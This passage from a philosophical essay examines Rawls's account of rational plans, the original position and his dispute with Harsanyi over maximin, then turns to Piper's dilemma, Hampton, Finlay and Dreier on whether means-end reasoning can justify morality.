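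The second reply appeals to what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the abilities become more developed or complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will generally prefer chess. Rawls presents this as a psychological tendency that other motives can outweigh, and adds that it doesn't favour any particular activity. So it gives Nadia a reason to take up music only if she shares the tendency, and even then painting might do just as well.

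### What deliberation adds

Once the counting principles have narrowed the options, Rawls thinks a person has to consult her own desires and ask how strong they are. The rational plan for her is the one in the maximal class that she would choose with "deliberative rationality", an idea he adapts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. This means the plan she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts, made no mistakes in reasoning, and vividly imagined carrying out each plan. In practice people know much less, so someone who does her best with the information she has may still choose badly. Rawls thinks she has no reason to reproach herself if she does.

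Deliberation of this kind can remove some ends. Rawls mentions a mathematician who wants to prove that π is an algebraic number, meaning that it solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Once the mathematician realises that no such proof is possible, he will give up the aim, much as Lena stopped caring about her painting. Learning where a desire came from can also weaken it. Rawls, who credits Richard Brandt for this point, doesn't reject a desire because of its origins. If Tom's thrift began in a miserable childhood but fits well into the best plan for him now, Rawls counts it as perfectly rational.

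Rawls also includes principles about time. A person should not care less about part of her life merely because it is far off, and she should act so that she will never have to blame herself later, however things turn out. Korsgaard's dental patient, who most wants to avoid the drill today, could ask why she should accept this. Rawls answers that someone who cares no more about her future self than about other people does not see herself as one enduring individual. That may be true, but it is a view about how she ought to see her life, and means-end reasoning doesn't supply it. His conception of rationality therefore demands more than the four axioms do. Even so, he says that we cannot work out which ends people will pursue from the definition of a rational plan alone. We also need facts about human needs and abilities and about the society people live in.

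### The man who counts blades of grass

To show how little the definition assumes, Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would be surprised to meet him and would first look for another explanation, such as an aversion to company, acquired early in life, that leads him to count grass to avoid dealing with people. But if the man really enjoys nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will centre on counting grass, and Rawls concludes that counting grass is his good.

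A value-based theorist can agree that the man should go on counting grass, since any other life would make him miserable. She will add that his life is still poor, because counting grass isn't worth much. Rawls doesn't have to settle whether she is right, because his principles of justice don't rank people's ends by their value. The man will have the same basic rights whether or not his life is good.

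Rawls is equally neutral about the word "good" in other cases. A good assassin has the skills that it is rational for conspirators to want in an assassin, and we can call him good at his job without approving of the job. Rawls says that rationality by itself is "not an adequate basis for the concept of right", so he finds another source for moral principles in the circumstances under which people choose them.

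### The original position

Rawls calls those circumstances the original position. He asks us to imagine people choosing, once and for all, the principles that will govern the main institutions of their society. They choose behind the veil of ignorance, so no one knows her social class, talents, psychological makeup or conception of the good, but everyone knows general facts about economics, politics and psychology. They take no interest in one another's interests, don't envy each other, and must agree unanimously.

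Rawls has to explain how the parties can choose rationally without knowing what they want. He assumes that they want more rather than less of the "primary goods", which include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and self-respect. He argues that these are useful for almost any plan of life. Someone who wants to count blades of grass, for example, needs freedom of movement and enough money to live on. When the veil lifts, some people may discover that for religious reasons they don't want more wealth, but nobody will make them accept it.

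Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles:

- Each person has an equal right to a full set of basic liberties.
- Social and economic inequalities are permissible only if they go with positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society.

The last requirement is the "difference principle". Liberty comes first, so once a society can effectively establish the basic liberties, nobody may trade them for more wealth.

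Since no one knows how she differs from the others, the same arguments will convince everyone, and Rawls says we can consider the reasoning of one person chosen at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* mentions the objection that this makes the agreement one person's rational choice and not really a social contract. The agreement is also very unlike the bargaining that Gauthier and Moehler describe, because if Rowan doesn't know that he is the better fighter, he can't use his strength to demand 60 units out of 100.

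### Which features are moral

Some of this is ordinary rational choice. The parties rank their options consistently, choose effective means, and try to get as many primary goods as they can. Rawls also makes the less usual assumption that a rational person isn't envious, so she would not accept a loss merely to ensure others have less. None of these features involves caring about other people.

The veil of ignorance can exclude proposals that involve no mistake about means and no inconsistent preference. Rawls observes that a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and that he would probably propose the opposite if he knew he was poor. Rawls excludes both proposals because he thinks people should not be able to tailor principles of justice to their own circumstances. He also says that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not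 a principle of justice, a moral judgement that a strong and purely self-interested bargainer has no reason to share.

Rawls's remarks on racism show how much his argument depends on the veil of ignorance. He says that from the original position, explicitly racist principles are irrational as well as unjust. This is plausible, since nobody ignorant of her own race would risk being in the oppressed group. But a member of the dominant group who knows his position and cares only about his own advantage might rationally support the same principles. So the principles are irrational only given the ignorance that Rawls imposes for moral reasons.

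The assumption that the parties take no interest in one another can also be mistaken for egoism, but their own ends may be religious or may concern third parties. Rawls points out that this assumption, combined with the veil of ignorance, has much the same effect as benevolence, because each party has to consider the good of everyone she might turn out to be. Nor do people in a society governed by the resulting principles need to be indifferent to each other.

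Rawls also assumes that the parties have a sense of justice and can rely on each other to comply with whatever they choose. Nobody behind the veil therefore has to answer Hobbes's Foole, who asked why he should keep a covenant when he could profit by breaking it.

Rawls writes that the argument for first principles needs both general facts and "moral conditions", and that the moral conditions enter through the description of the choice. He openly says that we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution. A critic may feel that this is cheating. Rawls's defence is that we check the conditions and the resulting principles against our considered moral judgements, and can revise any of them until they fit. This is a respectable way to work out what we believe about justice, but the conclusion then depends on those judgements, and someone who doesn't share them can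 reject the conclusion without being inconsistent.

### The dispute with Harsanyi

How much the description matters is clear from a disagreement with the economist John Harsanyi, who in the 1950s also imagined people choosing in ignorance of their own positions. He concluded that they would maximise average utility. Consider two societies, each with three equally large groups of people:

| | Worst position | Middle position | Best position | Average |
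|---|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Second society | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose first that a party assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone. Her expected utility is (2 + 10 + 12)/3 = 8 in the first society and (5 + 6 + 7)/3 = 6 in the second, so she should choose the first. Rawls grants that this reasoning is general. If she is equally likely to be any of n people, her expected utility is the sum of their utilities divided by n, which is the average.

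Rawls instead compares his two principles to the "maximin" rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst position is 2 in the first society and 5 in the second, so a party who follows this rule will choose the second.

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. Rawls considers a choice between an option that yields either 0 or n and one that yields either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, someone following maximin would give up the possibility of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls agrees that this is irrational. He recommends the rule only when three conditions hold: the person has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, she cares very little about gaining more than the minimum she can guarantee, and the other options could have outcomes she can hardly accept.

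On the first condition, Rawls and Harsanyi describe the parties' ignorance differently. Harsanyi treats having no information about one's position as a reason to consider every position equally likely, whereas Rawls says the parties have no basis for any probabilities. The probabilities can easily change the result. If the chance of the worst position is q, and the middle and best positions are equally likely, the expected utility is 11 − 9q in the first society and 6.5 − 1.5q in the second. A party should prefer the first if q is less than 0.6 and the second if it is greater. If she cannot assign any value to q, she cannot use this calculation to choose.

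Rawls argues that the parties shouldn't assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, because they know very little about which societies are possible and have to choose principles they could justify to their descendants. These are good reasons for caution. But assuming equal chances seems just as impartial as complete ignorance, so the demand for fairness doesn't by itself favour his version of the original position.

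Much then depends on his other two conditions, and on what the numbers measure. If they measure income, a party may care far more about avoiding 2 than about getting 12. Suppose incomes of 2, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 12 have utilities for her of 0, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. With equal chances, her expected utility is 0.65 in the first society and 0.85 in the second, so even Harsanyi's method favours the second. But if the numbers in the table are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, they already reflect her caution. A party who satisfies the four axioms and accepts equal chances must then choose the first society.

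Rawls acknowledges that if the parties are very averse to risk, the average principle will come close to the difference principle in practice. His argument is stronger when the worst position involves slavery or religious persecution, which people might refuse to risk for any amount of money. In his preface to the revised edition, he says that the argument for the difference principle is less evident than the argument for equal liberties and fair opportunity.

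The result changes again if we remove the veil altogether, so that everyone knows which position she will occupy. Suppose each person would have the same rank in either society. The people who would get 10 or 12 prefer the first society, and those who would get 2 prefer the second. They can't all agree, although a majority would vote for the first. Everyone in this case is as rational as the parties behind the veil.

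### How Rawls changed his description of the theory

Early in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls the theory of justice "a part, perhaps the most significant part, of the theory of rational choice". This encouraged readers to think that he was deriving justice from rationality. Reviewing the first edition in *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, Feinberg called the book "unremittingly rationalistic in spirit" and quoted Rawls's hope for "a kind of moral geometry". But Rawls's remark about rational choice was already misleading when he made it, because the book described moral conditions on the choice of principles.

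Rawls also changed his account of primary goods. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* described them as things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls says he had left it unclear whether what counts as a primary good depends only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the second view in his 1980 Dewey Lectures. There he described people as having two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He redefined primary goods as what free and equal citizens need to develop and use these powers.

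Rawls changed the parties' motives accordingly. Piper (1987), in *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice*, reports that the lectures give them a highest-order interest in developing and exercising their sense of justice. She objects that this assumes the motive the argument was supposed to justify. A party with this interest is no longer just trying to get what she needs for an unknown plan of life. If she turned out to be Caligula, she could not regard her sense of justice as a nuisance to get rid of, because she would have chosen principles partly to exercise it.

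In a footnote in *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) retracts his earlier remark, calling it a mistake and "very misleading". He says he should have written that his theory uses an account of rational choice *subject to reasonable conditions*. The parties deliberate rationally, but the veil of ignorance and the other constraints express what is reasonable, and the parties can't bargain them away. This is what he means by calling the reasonable prior to the rational. The original remark is still in the revised edition, which incorporates changes Rawls made in 1975, ten years before he withdrew it.

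Gauthier welcomed the footnote. In *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, he says that it shows a much clearer understanding of the theory than Rawls had when he wrote the book. Rawls had never shown that principles of justice are principles of rational choice, and Gauthier was appropriating the idea to try to show this himself.

In the 1985 essay, Rawls also narrowed his aim to a conception of justice for constitutional democracies that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could accept. He starts from an idea he finds in the public culture of these democracies, that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal persons. The original position is a "device of representation" that helps people work out what this idea requires. Anyone can enter it by arguing for principles under the same restrictions. Just as someone can play Monopoly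 without being a landlord, she can do this without committing herself to a theory of the self.

### Why he thinks the reasonable cannot come from the rational

Rawls developed the distinction in the second lecture of *Political Liberalism* (1993). Clements and Hauptmann (2002), in *The Reasonable and the Rational Capacities in Political Analysis*, quote his description of reasonable persons as "ready to propose principles and standards as fair terms of cooperation" and willing to abide by them if others will. They illustrate the difference with disappointment and resentment. Someone who fails because of bad luck to get what she wanted is disappointed. If she fails because a rival has fixed the game, she is also resentful, which shows that she has a sense of right as well as a sense of her own good.

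In everyday speech, we use "rational" and "reasonable" differently. When people with a strong bargaining position insist on harsh terms, we can say that their demand is perfectly rational but still very unreasonable. If Rowan demands 60 units because he knows that refusing would leave Collins worse off, we can call him unreasonable without implying that he has miscalculated.

Rawls thinks that fair cooperation requires people to be both reasonable and rational. If they were only reasonable, they would have no ends of their own to advance by cooperating, and if they were only rational, they would not recognise that other people's claims are valid in their own right. Attempts to derive the reasonable from the rational assume that only the reasonable needs a foundation, and Rawls sees no good reason to treat the two differently.

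Rawls conjectures that the reasonable can't be derived from the rational, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He says the best one can do is examine the serious attempts, such as Gauthier's. He thinks that they fail, and that where they seem to succeed they rely at some point on conditions that already express the reasonable. Gauthier's rule that nobody may bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off might be such a condition. Gauthier would answer that the rule is itself rational, since others won't willingly keep terms that reward theft. But this answer depends on their ability to withhold cooperation. If someone can take what he wants from people who can't resist, the rule needs a different defence, and fairness is the obvious one.

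Clements and Hauptmann argue that explanations of political behaviour also need both capacities. They claim that ideas of right influence people's choices even in experiments designed to encourage pure calculation. If so, few people are merely rational. However, Clements and Hauptmann understand the reasonable capacity much more broadly than Rawls does. In their view, a slave owner who appeals to the superiority of his race exercises it, as does an inquisitor who invokes the will of God. Having some sense of right is therefore not enough to lead anyone to Rawls's principles. He needs people who want terms that others could accept as free and equal persons, and wanting such terms is a substantive value.

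### Whether a purely rational person has a reason to be fair

Suppose a ruler has loyal guards, needs nothing from his subjects, and has no desire to treat them fairly. We tell him that he would have chosen equal liberties if he hadn't known who he was. He can admit this and reply that he does know who he is. Rawls agrees that a hypothetical agreement can't bind people just because they would have made it. It matters only because they would have made it under fair conditions, and the ruler doesn't care whether the conditions are fair.

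Gauthier and others can therefore object that Rawls has left such a person without a reason to be fair. Clements and Hauptmann attribute to Kant the view that a merely rational agent could understand the moral law and be unmoved by it. Rawls's distinction has the same implication, because the ruler is fully rational in Rawls's sense if he takes good means to his ends. A Humean about reasons will conclude that the ruler has no reason to change. A value-based theorist can say that the subjects' claims give the ruler a reason whether or not he cares about them, but she can't support this by pointing to a mistake in his means-end reasoning.

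Rawls could reply that the objection treats rationality as the only source of reasons, which is what he denies. If someone asked why she should take the means to her ends, it would also be hard to give her a reason that didn't assume she should. This is a fair point, but a person who never took the means to her ends would fail at nearly everything she tried, whereas the ruler may do very well without being reasonable. The objection is therefore strongest if reasons have to come from what the agent wants, and much weaker if other people's claims can provide them.

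Rawls's theory is also meant for a limited audience. In the 1985 essay, he says that justification is addressed to people who disagree with us and must start from premises we share with them. Democratic citizens who accept the ideal of fair cooperation can use the original position to settle what that ideal requires, even if it does nothing to persuade a tyrant. Rawls had a similarly limited aim in *A Theory of Justice*, where he asked whether keeping a sense of justice is rational for people in a just society who have already acquired one. Such people, whose position differs from the ruler's, have reason to want others to be just and can usually rely on them to be.

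Being reasonable limits what people may do to achieve their ends, but it leaves them to decide what those ends are. In a passage that Piper quotes, Rawls writes that someone who enjoys seeing others in positions of lesser liberty "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment". Citizens designing just institutions should therefore give no weight to Caligula's pleasure in cruelty, but should let the grass counter pursue his in peace. Rawls doesn't say that Caligula's pleasure is irrational, and the counting principles would not show that it is.

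## Whether adding values begs the question

A ruler who doesn't care about fairness can follow every step of Rawls's argument and go on ruling as before. He may also accuse Rawls of begging the question against him, on the grounds that the original position yields fair principles only because Rawls built fairness into it. Adrian Piper makes a similar complaint about most attempts to defend morality as a means to people's ends.

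### Persuading, giving a reason and justifying

An argument begs the question against someone if it relies on a premise that she would have no grounds to accept unless she already accepted the conclusion. It isn't enough that she rejects the premise, or anyone could make an opponent's argument beg the question just by stubbornly refusing to accept its premises. Two people who both think cruelty is wrong can use that premise to settle whether to ban bear-baiting, but the same argument would beg the question against someone who doubts that anything is wrong.

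Hubin shows how a fair demand can turn into a question-begging one. Everyone can agree that a theory of practical rationality must make demands that people could fail to meet. He contrasts such a theory with the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands the sun to set when it was going to set anyway, and so has no real authority over it. A Humean can also agree that the theory should criticise some of what people pursue, since they often pursue things that won't serve their ends. But a critic who adds that the theory must criticise ultimate ends for what they are in themselves is only requiring the Humean to give up Humeanism. The critic may have a good argument for that requirement, but can't use the requirement as a neutral test.

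Suppose a king called Osric wants above all to conquer his neighbours, for its own sake and not for land or safety. He has no false beliefs, his preferences satisfy the four axioms, and he always takes the best means to his ends. His general has the same ambition but is vain and superstitious.

A surveyor warns the general that the river will flood in March and drown his army. She has excellent evidence, and the general has a reason to wait because he wants to win, but he is too vain to be persuaded. Then an astrologer persuades him that the stars forbid the march, which nobody has any justification for believing.

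The surveyor also tells Osric that his invasion will starve thousands of villagers. This claim is well justified, and Osric believes it, but he doesn't care. On the Humean theory of reasons, the villagers' hunger gives him a reason to stay at home only if staying would serve something he wants, whereas on a value-based theory it gives him a strong reason, which he ignores. People who say that a moral argument "fails" against someone like Osric may mean that it won't persuade him, that it gives him no reason, or that nothing adequate supports its conclusion. It obviously won't persuade him, but that doesn't show that it gives him no reason or that its conclusion lacks adequate support.

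### Piper's dilemma

To avoid begging the question, a philosopher can try to appeal only to ends that her audience already has. Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, criticises one version of this strategy, which defends a moral theory as the best means to an agent's final ends, whatever they may be. She calls this version "instrumentalism", but "instrumentalist justification" is a better name, because someone can believe that practical rationality is only instrumental without trying to justify morality.

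The strategy attracts people who think reason can't justify final ends. In *General Introduction to the Project*, a chapter of a later book, Piper says such people must either justify social arrangements as a means to satisfying desires or accept that nobody can rationally justify the arrangements. The strategy also seems to offer a kind of objectivity. Scientists trust a prediction more when disinterested observers confirm it. Similarly, if people with very different ends all find that a moral theory serves them well, the case for it doesn't seem to depend on what any one of them wants.

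Piper's first example is courtesy. Being courteous means losing some opportunities to vent your irritation or be witty at someone else's expense. But you can vent your irritation just as well by kicking a pillow, and Piper suggests whoopee cushions as an outlet for the wit. People are more willing to help you if you are polite to them, as long as your ends don't seem to threaten theirs, and you can't know in advance whose help you will need. So almost everyone is better off being courteous, whatever else they want.

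Courtesy also benefits Osric, who is charming to foreign ambassadors until his army is ready. Piper's own example is a person who uses courtesy to collect political favours, then uses the favours to ruin his enemies. Piper concludes that serving everyone's ends isn't a moral justification for courtesy, because some of those ends are immoral.

Her second example is giving your money away, which makes it harder to indulge expensive tastes, buy your parents a house, educate your children well or cope with an emergency. Giving makes sense if you care more about, for example, ending a famine than about any of these things. Piper calls such concerns "beneficent" ends. Someone who lacks them may not even recognise the case for giving as an argument. To her it will sound like a remark about what other people's ends require. You could tell her that she ought to be more beneficent, or to want to be,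 or to want to want to be, but none of this shows that giving would serve any end she actually has.

Piper calls an action like this a "shrinking means", because the fewer ends it serves, the fewer people have an instrumental reason to do it. The dilemma is then:

1. An instrumentalist justification appeals either to final ends of every kind or only to those that meet some moral restriction.
2. If it appeals to ends of every kind, it supports immoral ends too, so it doesn't justify anything morally.
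3. If it appeals only to moral ends, it gives nothing to people who lack them, and the moral restriction does the justifying instead of the means-end reasoning.
4. So means-end reasoning can't provide a moral justification that holds for everyone.

### How strong the dilemma is

One might object to the second premise that a public road is useful to bank robbers as well as ambulances, but nobody thinks this makes it wrong to build one. Piper could agree, since she isn't saying that courtesy is wrong. Her point is that we want moral judgements to give us grounds to criticise Osric if he drops his good manners on the day they stop being useful, and the argument from usefulness gives us none. In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper says that the whole point of a moral theory is to guide people correctly when self-interest obscures what is right.

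Hobbes and Gauthier would reject this description of what they need. For them, a rule against theft is moral because it restrains everyone impartially, and people have reason to follow it because it is in each person's interest. The dilemma doesn't refute that view, but it does show that they have to give up the claim that a person who could safely ignore the rule would still have reason to obey it.

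Humeans might also question how Piper gets from many people's reasons to an objective one. She says that you have an objective reason to be courteous because courtesy promotes *everyone's* ends, not just yours. A Humean would say that courtesy gives each person a separate reason, because it serves her own ends. That it also serves a stranger's ends gives her a further reason only if she cares about the stranger. So even a rule that served everybody would rest on private reasons that happened to coincide, and anyone could lose hers if her circumstances changed.

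The third premise contains two claims. One is that people without beneficent ends have been given no reason to give their money away, which is true if all reasons have to come from a person's ends. The other is that means-end reasoning adds nothing to the justification even for people who have those ends. Piper argues that an action taken to achieve a beneficent end is itself beneficent. We can approve of the action without knowing that it is *efficient*. If handing out fliers helped the hungry less efficiently than giving money, it would still be beneficent, and a beneficent person could justify it in the same way.

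Someone might object that needing to be warm to be kind to your colleagues doesn't make it virtuous to put on a second pair of woolly socks. Piper replies that we can call it virtuous insofar as it promotes kindness, though we don't have to. She adds that a virtuous means doesn't make its end virtuous, so even if courtesy is a virtue, the ends it serves may not be.

Piper's claim about efficiency still goes too far. Suppose $100 would feed ten people, an afternoon spent handing out fliers would raise enough to feed one, and a woman can do only one or the other. If she cares about the hungry, she should give the money, and she needs means-end reasoning to see this. Piper says that efficiency would normally matter to such a person only because one option might be a greater burden on her. But people who want to end a famine usually care how many people they feed. Even calling the fliers beneficent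 assumes they help someone. Means-end reasoning therefore does a lot to determine *which* beneficent action is best. But it doesn't explain why anyone should be beneficent, and Piper needs only this weaker claim for her conclusion.

### Rawls's parties and Brandt's chooser

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper says that philosophers who use the strategy have two options. They can water down their prescriptions until almost anyone has reason to follow them, as she thinks Sidgwick did, and end up with little more than a defence of the status quo. Or they can demand a great deal and speak only to the few who already share their aspirations, as she thinks Rawls did in his later work.

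Piper's main objection to Rawls concerns the interest in justice that he later gave the parties in the original position. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that it conflicts with his assumption that the parties take no interest in one another, because a party who wants above all to be just will want everyone to get a fair share of the primary goods, not just to get as many as she can for herself. She adds that Rawls's argument loses its appeal to cynics and opportunists, who may think that only naive or comfortable people put justice first. Piper concludes that the parties must choose his two principles because he has stipulated that this is what they most want to do, which replaces a means-end argument with a deduction from a moral premise.

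This is right about the moral premise, but it exaggerates how much follows from it. A person can want to act justly without knowing which principles are just. Two parties with the same interest in justice could disagree about whether to maximise average utility or to help the least advantaged first, as Rawls and Harsanyi did. Rawls needs the rest of his argument to get from a sense of justice to the difference principle. He does assume that justice matters, which Osric denies.

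Brandt tried to do without such an assumption. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper says that Brandt hoped to escape a common criticism of Rawls, that the original position was biased from the start towards liberal democracy. But Osric's desire for conquest might pass Brandt's test, so to exclude him Brandt must consider only *benevolent* people. Piper complained that this restriction decides the outcome in advance.

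Benevolent people would still have to find out which code does the most good, which could be very difficult. But no amount of such research would show Osric that he should be benevolent. Piper thinks Brandt is worse off than Rawls in one way, because Rawls can at least check his moral premises against our considered judgements.

### Arguing with people who share some values

The simplest reply to Piper is that nobody can argue with everyone. If Osric doesn't care about other people at all, there may be nothing more to say to him, and moral philosophers can work on the many questions that divide people who do care. Piper finds this reply in Philippa Foot, Gilbert Harman and Rawls's later work.

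She answers that an argument addressed only to beneficent people depends on ends they might lose. People often become less generous as they get older and have families to support, and the case for giving their money away would then lapse. She also says that a moral theory must let us judge people who don't share our ends. If we can say only that Osric's invasion would frustrate *our* beneficent aims, we haven't yet said that it is wrong.

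But an argument can be addressed to some people and reach a conclusion about someone else. Two doctors who both care about health can agree that a third man is ill, even if he doesn't mind and isn't listening. Osric's neighbours can likewise start from values they share and conclude that his invasion would be wrong. This doesn't beg the question against any of them, since they all accept those values, or against Osric, since he isn't taking part in the discussion.

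It is less clear whether their conclusion gives Osric a reason to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Foot's point that a rule of etiquette can apply to a person whatever her ends are without giving her a reason to follow it. A guest who licks his plate is rude even if he has no interest in manners. If moral rules are like this, Osric can admit that conquest is wrong and ask why that should stop him. His neighbours can still condemn him, but they can say he is ignoring a reason only if they hold that some reasons don't depend on what a person wants.

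A worse problem arises if the *only* support for a value is that the people discussing it share it. Osric's officers share a love of conquest, so they too can argue about which city to attack first without begging the question against each other. The neighbours need some further reason to think that their own starting point is better than the officers'.

Reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of revising principles and considered judgements until they fit each other, is supposed to justify the added values. Its purpose is to work out which moral beliefs we should hold, so failing to convert Osric doesn't count against it. This is a sensible answer to the charge that the values are unjustified. People have to start from something they believe, and a value that explains many of their firmest judgements and survives their attempts to find counterexamples has more support than one they have simply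 asserted.

The method is less impressive when Osric uses it. He might start with the judgement that the strong should rule the weak, notice that he feels some pity for a captured city, and dismiss the pity because it doesn't fit his principle. Makin (2012) attacks a closely related method, in which philosophers confirm general rules by their intuitions about cases and then use the rules to overturn "aberrant" intuitions that don't match. Osric would be treating his pity as aberrant in this way. If his judgements end up coherent, the neighbours can't fault him for failing to reach equilibrium.

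They can still say that his firmest judgements are mistaken. They may be justified, just as someone can be justified in trusting her eyesight even if she can't convince a person who distrusts all eyesight. But they would be relying on a substantive value, and they would be wrong to tell Osric that they had derived it from rationality.

### Ends that nearly everyone has

Piper's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which is to restrict people's ends to nonmoral ones. Her argument that means-end reasoning contributes nothing applies to what she calls "morally specific" ends, which we describe with words such as "good", "fair" or "beneficent". Hobbes and Moehler instead restrict people's ends to things like staying alive and living in peace. Staying alive isn't a moral end, so it can't make the means to it moral merely by association. It also isn't obvious that moral rules are a good way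 to stay alive, and Hobbes needed a long argument to show this. Osric can't accuse him of begging the question simply for appealing to survival, because Osric wants to survive too.

Osric's wish to survive may not be strong enough to stop him from invading, as with Marek, the officer who preferred war to a quiet life. Suppose his utility is 1 for conquest, 0.5 for a peaceful life at home and 0 for death in battle, and that if he invades he will either win or die. Against a strong neighbour he has a 30% chance of winning, so the invasion is worth only 0.3 to him and he has reason to keep the peace. Against a weak neighbour his chance is 90%, so the invasion is worth 0.9 and he should attack. His wish to survive therefore gives him a reason to respect other countries only if they can defend themselves.

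A contractarian could say that survival ought to come first, so no conquest is worth a 10% risk of death. Osric denies this without being inconsistent. If the contractarian then insists that a rational person must put survival first, he begs the question against Osric, even though survival is not a moral end. Whether a premise begs the question depends on whether Osric accepts it or has grounds to accept it, not on whether it contains a moral word.

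Nearly everyone else puts survival above conquest, but the fact that most people want something doesn't show that a person who doesn't want it is making a mistake. This widespread preference does make the contractarian's argument useful, because the argument gives a reason to almost everyone who hears it. It might also make Osric easier to restrain, if enough people join forces to lower his chance of winning below 50%.

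So a justification of moral rules can use non-moral ends and rely heavily on means-end reasoning, and Piper's dilemma doesn't rule it out. Such a justification instead faces the difficulty she raised about courtesy, because a rule that serves Osric's interest in survival also keeps him alive to conquer someone weaker.

### Hampton's companion argument

Another reply is that the instrumentalist also begs the question. When Osric says that nobody has given him a reason to be fair, he assumes that people have reason to take the means to their ends, and that assumption needs justification too. According to its publisher, Hampton's book *The Authority of Reason* rejects the assumption that one can understand instrumental reasons "without appeal to objective authority".

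Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, quotes her on why the instrumental "ought" is no easier to explain than the moral one. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. What a person instrumentally ought to do depends on what she wants, but the claim that she *ought* to take the means is not itself a desire.
2. The authority of that "ought" can't come from a further desire to take the means to one's ends, because then people who lacked the further desire would be exempt.
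3. So anyone who thinks that people ought to take the means to their ends accepts a norm whose authority doesn't depend on desire.
4. So she can't reject moral norms merely because their authority wouldn't depend on desire.

Suppose Osric's general wants to capture a city, knows that he must order ladders to do it, and never gets round to ordering them. Osric thinks this is irrational, and would still think so if the general said that he had no particular desire to be effective. Osric therefore accepts at least one norm that applies to people whether or not they care about it, so he can't dismiss a norm against conquest by saying that norms of this kind are too mysterious to exist.

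This is a good reply to someone whose only objection to moral norms is that they are mysterious, but it doesn't show that any moral norms exist. Osric can agree that a norm against conquest is *possible* and still say he has seen no argument for it. The reply also doesn't show that Rawls is entitled to a particular value, since an enemy of Rawls could use the same reasoning to defend a norm in favour of conquest.

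In one instrumentalist response, *Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) replies to Hampton that the authority of means-end reasoning is no more problematic than that of deductive reasoning about what to believe. Everyone who argues relies on deduction, so the comparison gives means-end reasoning some support. But it doesn't by itself show that the authority of moral norms is more problematic, and Hampton's opponents need some difference between moral and instrumental norms.

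Hubin divides the Humean position into two claims. The first is that a reason to pursue an end gives us a reason to take the means to it, and almost everyone accepts this in some form. The second is that reasons come ultimately from what people value or desire, and Kantians and believers in objective value reject this. A Humean who uses the second claim to argue that Osric has no reason to be fair begs the question against them, just as they would beg the question against her by assuming that he has one.

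Finlay avoids the problem more drastically, by denying that there is any instrumental norm. He argues that a genuine command of reason must be one that people can violate and can reasonably be expected to follow. He thinks no version of "take the means to your ends" meets both conditions. If it applies to everything a person *desires*, people can't reasonably be expected to follow it. Someone might value world peace but believe that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He will rightly refuse, and it would be unreasonable to tell him to stop valuing peace. If it applies only to ends that a person is set on achieving, Finlay holds that nobody can violate it, because someone who won't take any means to an end isn't set on achieving it.

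If Finlay is right, Humeans aren't assuming a norm they can't explain, and Hampton's comparison lacks its starting premise. But his view is hard to believe when applied to particular people. Broome's man on the windowsill seemed to intend to live, and to know that he had to climb out of the window, while he sat there singing. Finlay would have to say that the man didn't really intend to live or didn't really see what he had to do. Osric would also have to stop calling his general irrational and say only that the general can't have wanted the city very much.

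### Dreier and the tortoise

James Dreier offers the kind of difference that Hampton's opponents need. He accepts an instrumental norm, which Jollimore (2005) quotes in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* as the "means/ends rule". Under this rule, if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to take that action. Dreier argues that the rule has a special status because nobody could have reasons without it. His argument adapts a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

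In the dialogue, Achilles shows a tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that *if* the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without persuading him, because the tortoise won't draw inferences from the premises he has.

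The general with no ladders could be like the tortoise. He wants the city and believes he needs ladders, but he doesn't apply means-end reasoning to what he wants. Giving him the additional end of being instrumentally rational wouldn't help, because he wouldn't take the means to that end either.

Dreier concludes from this that we couldn't give a reason to someone who refused to reason from ends to means, because he would do nothing about whatever we showed him. Someone who refuses to accept moral norms, like Osric, still responds to all sorts of reasons. Dreier therefore thinks that a person must accept the means-end norm to be able to receive reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. If he is right, instrumentalists can accept this norm without proof and still demand proof of the others.

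The first part of this is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if nobody can have practical reasons without a disposition to take means to ends, this doesn't settle what anyone has reason to do. People can't follow spoken advice unless they can hear, but that doesn't mean all good advice is about hearing. Similarly, Osric has to be able to reason about means whether he is acting on a reason to spare his neighbours or a reason to conquer them, so the means-end norm doesn't determine which reasons he has.

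The parallel with belief makes the problem clearer. The tortoise won't accept anything he would have to infer, so nobody can argue him into believing that the two sides are equal. Yet he may have a good reason to believe it, because his premises support it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, citing Jollimore, the available evidence might give a person a reason to believe something whether or not he is disposed to draw the inference.

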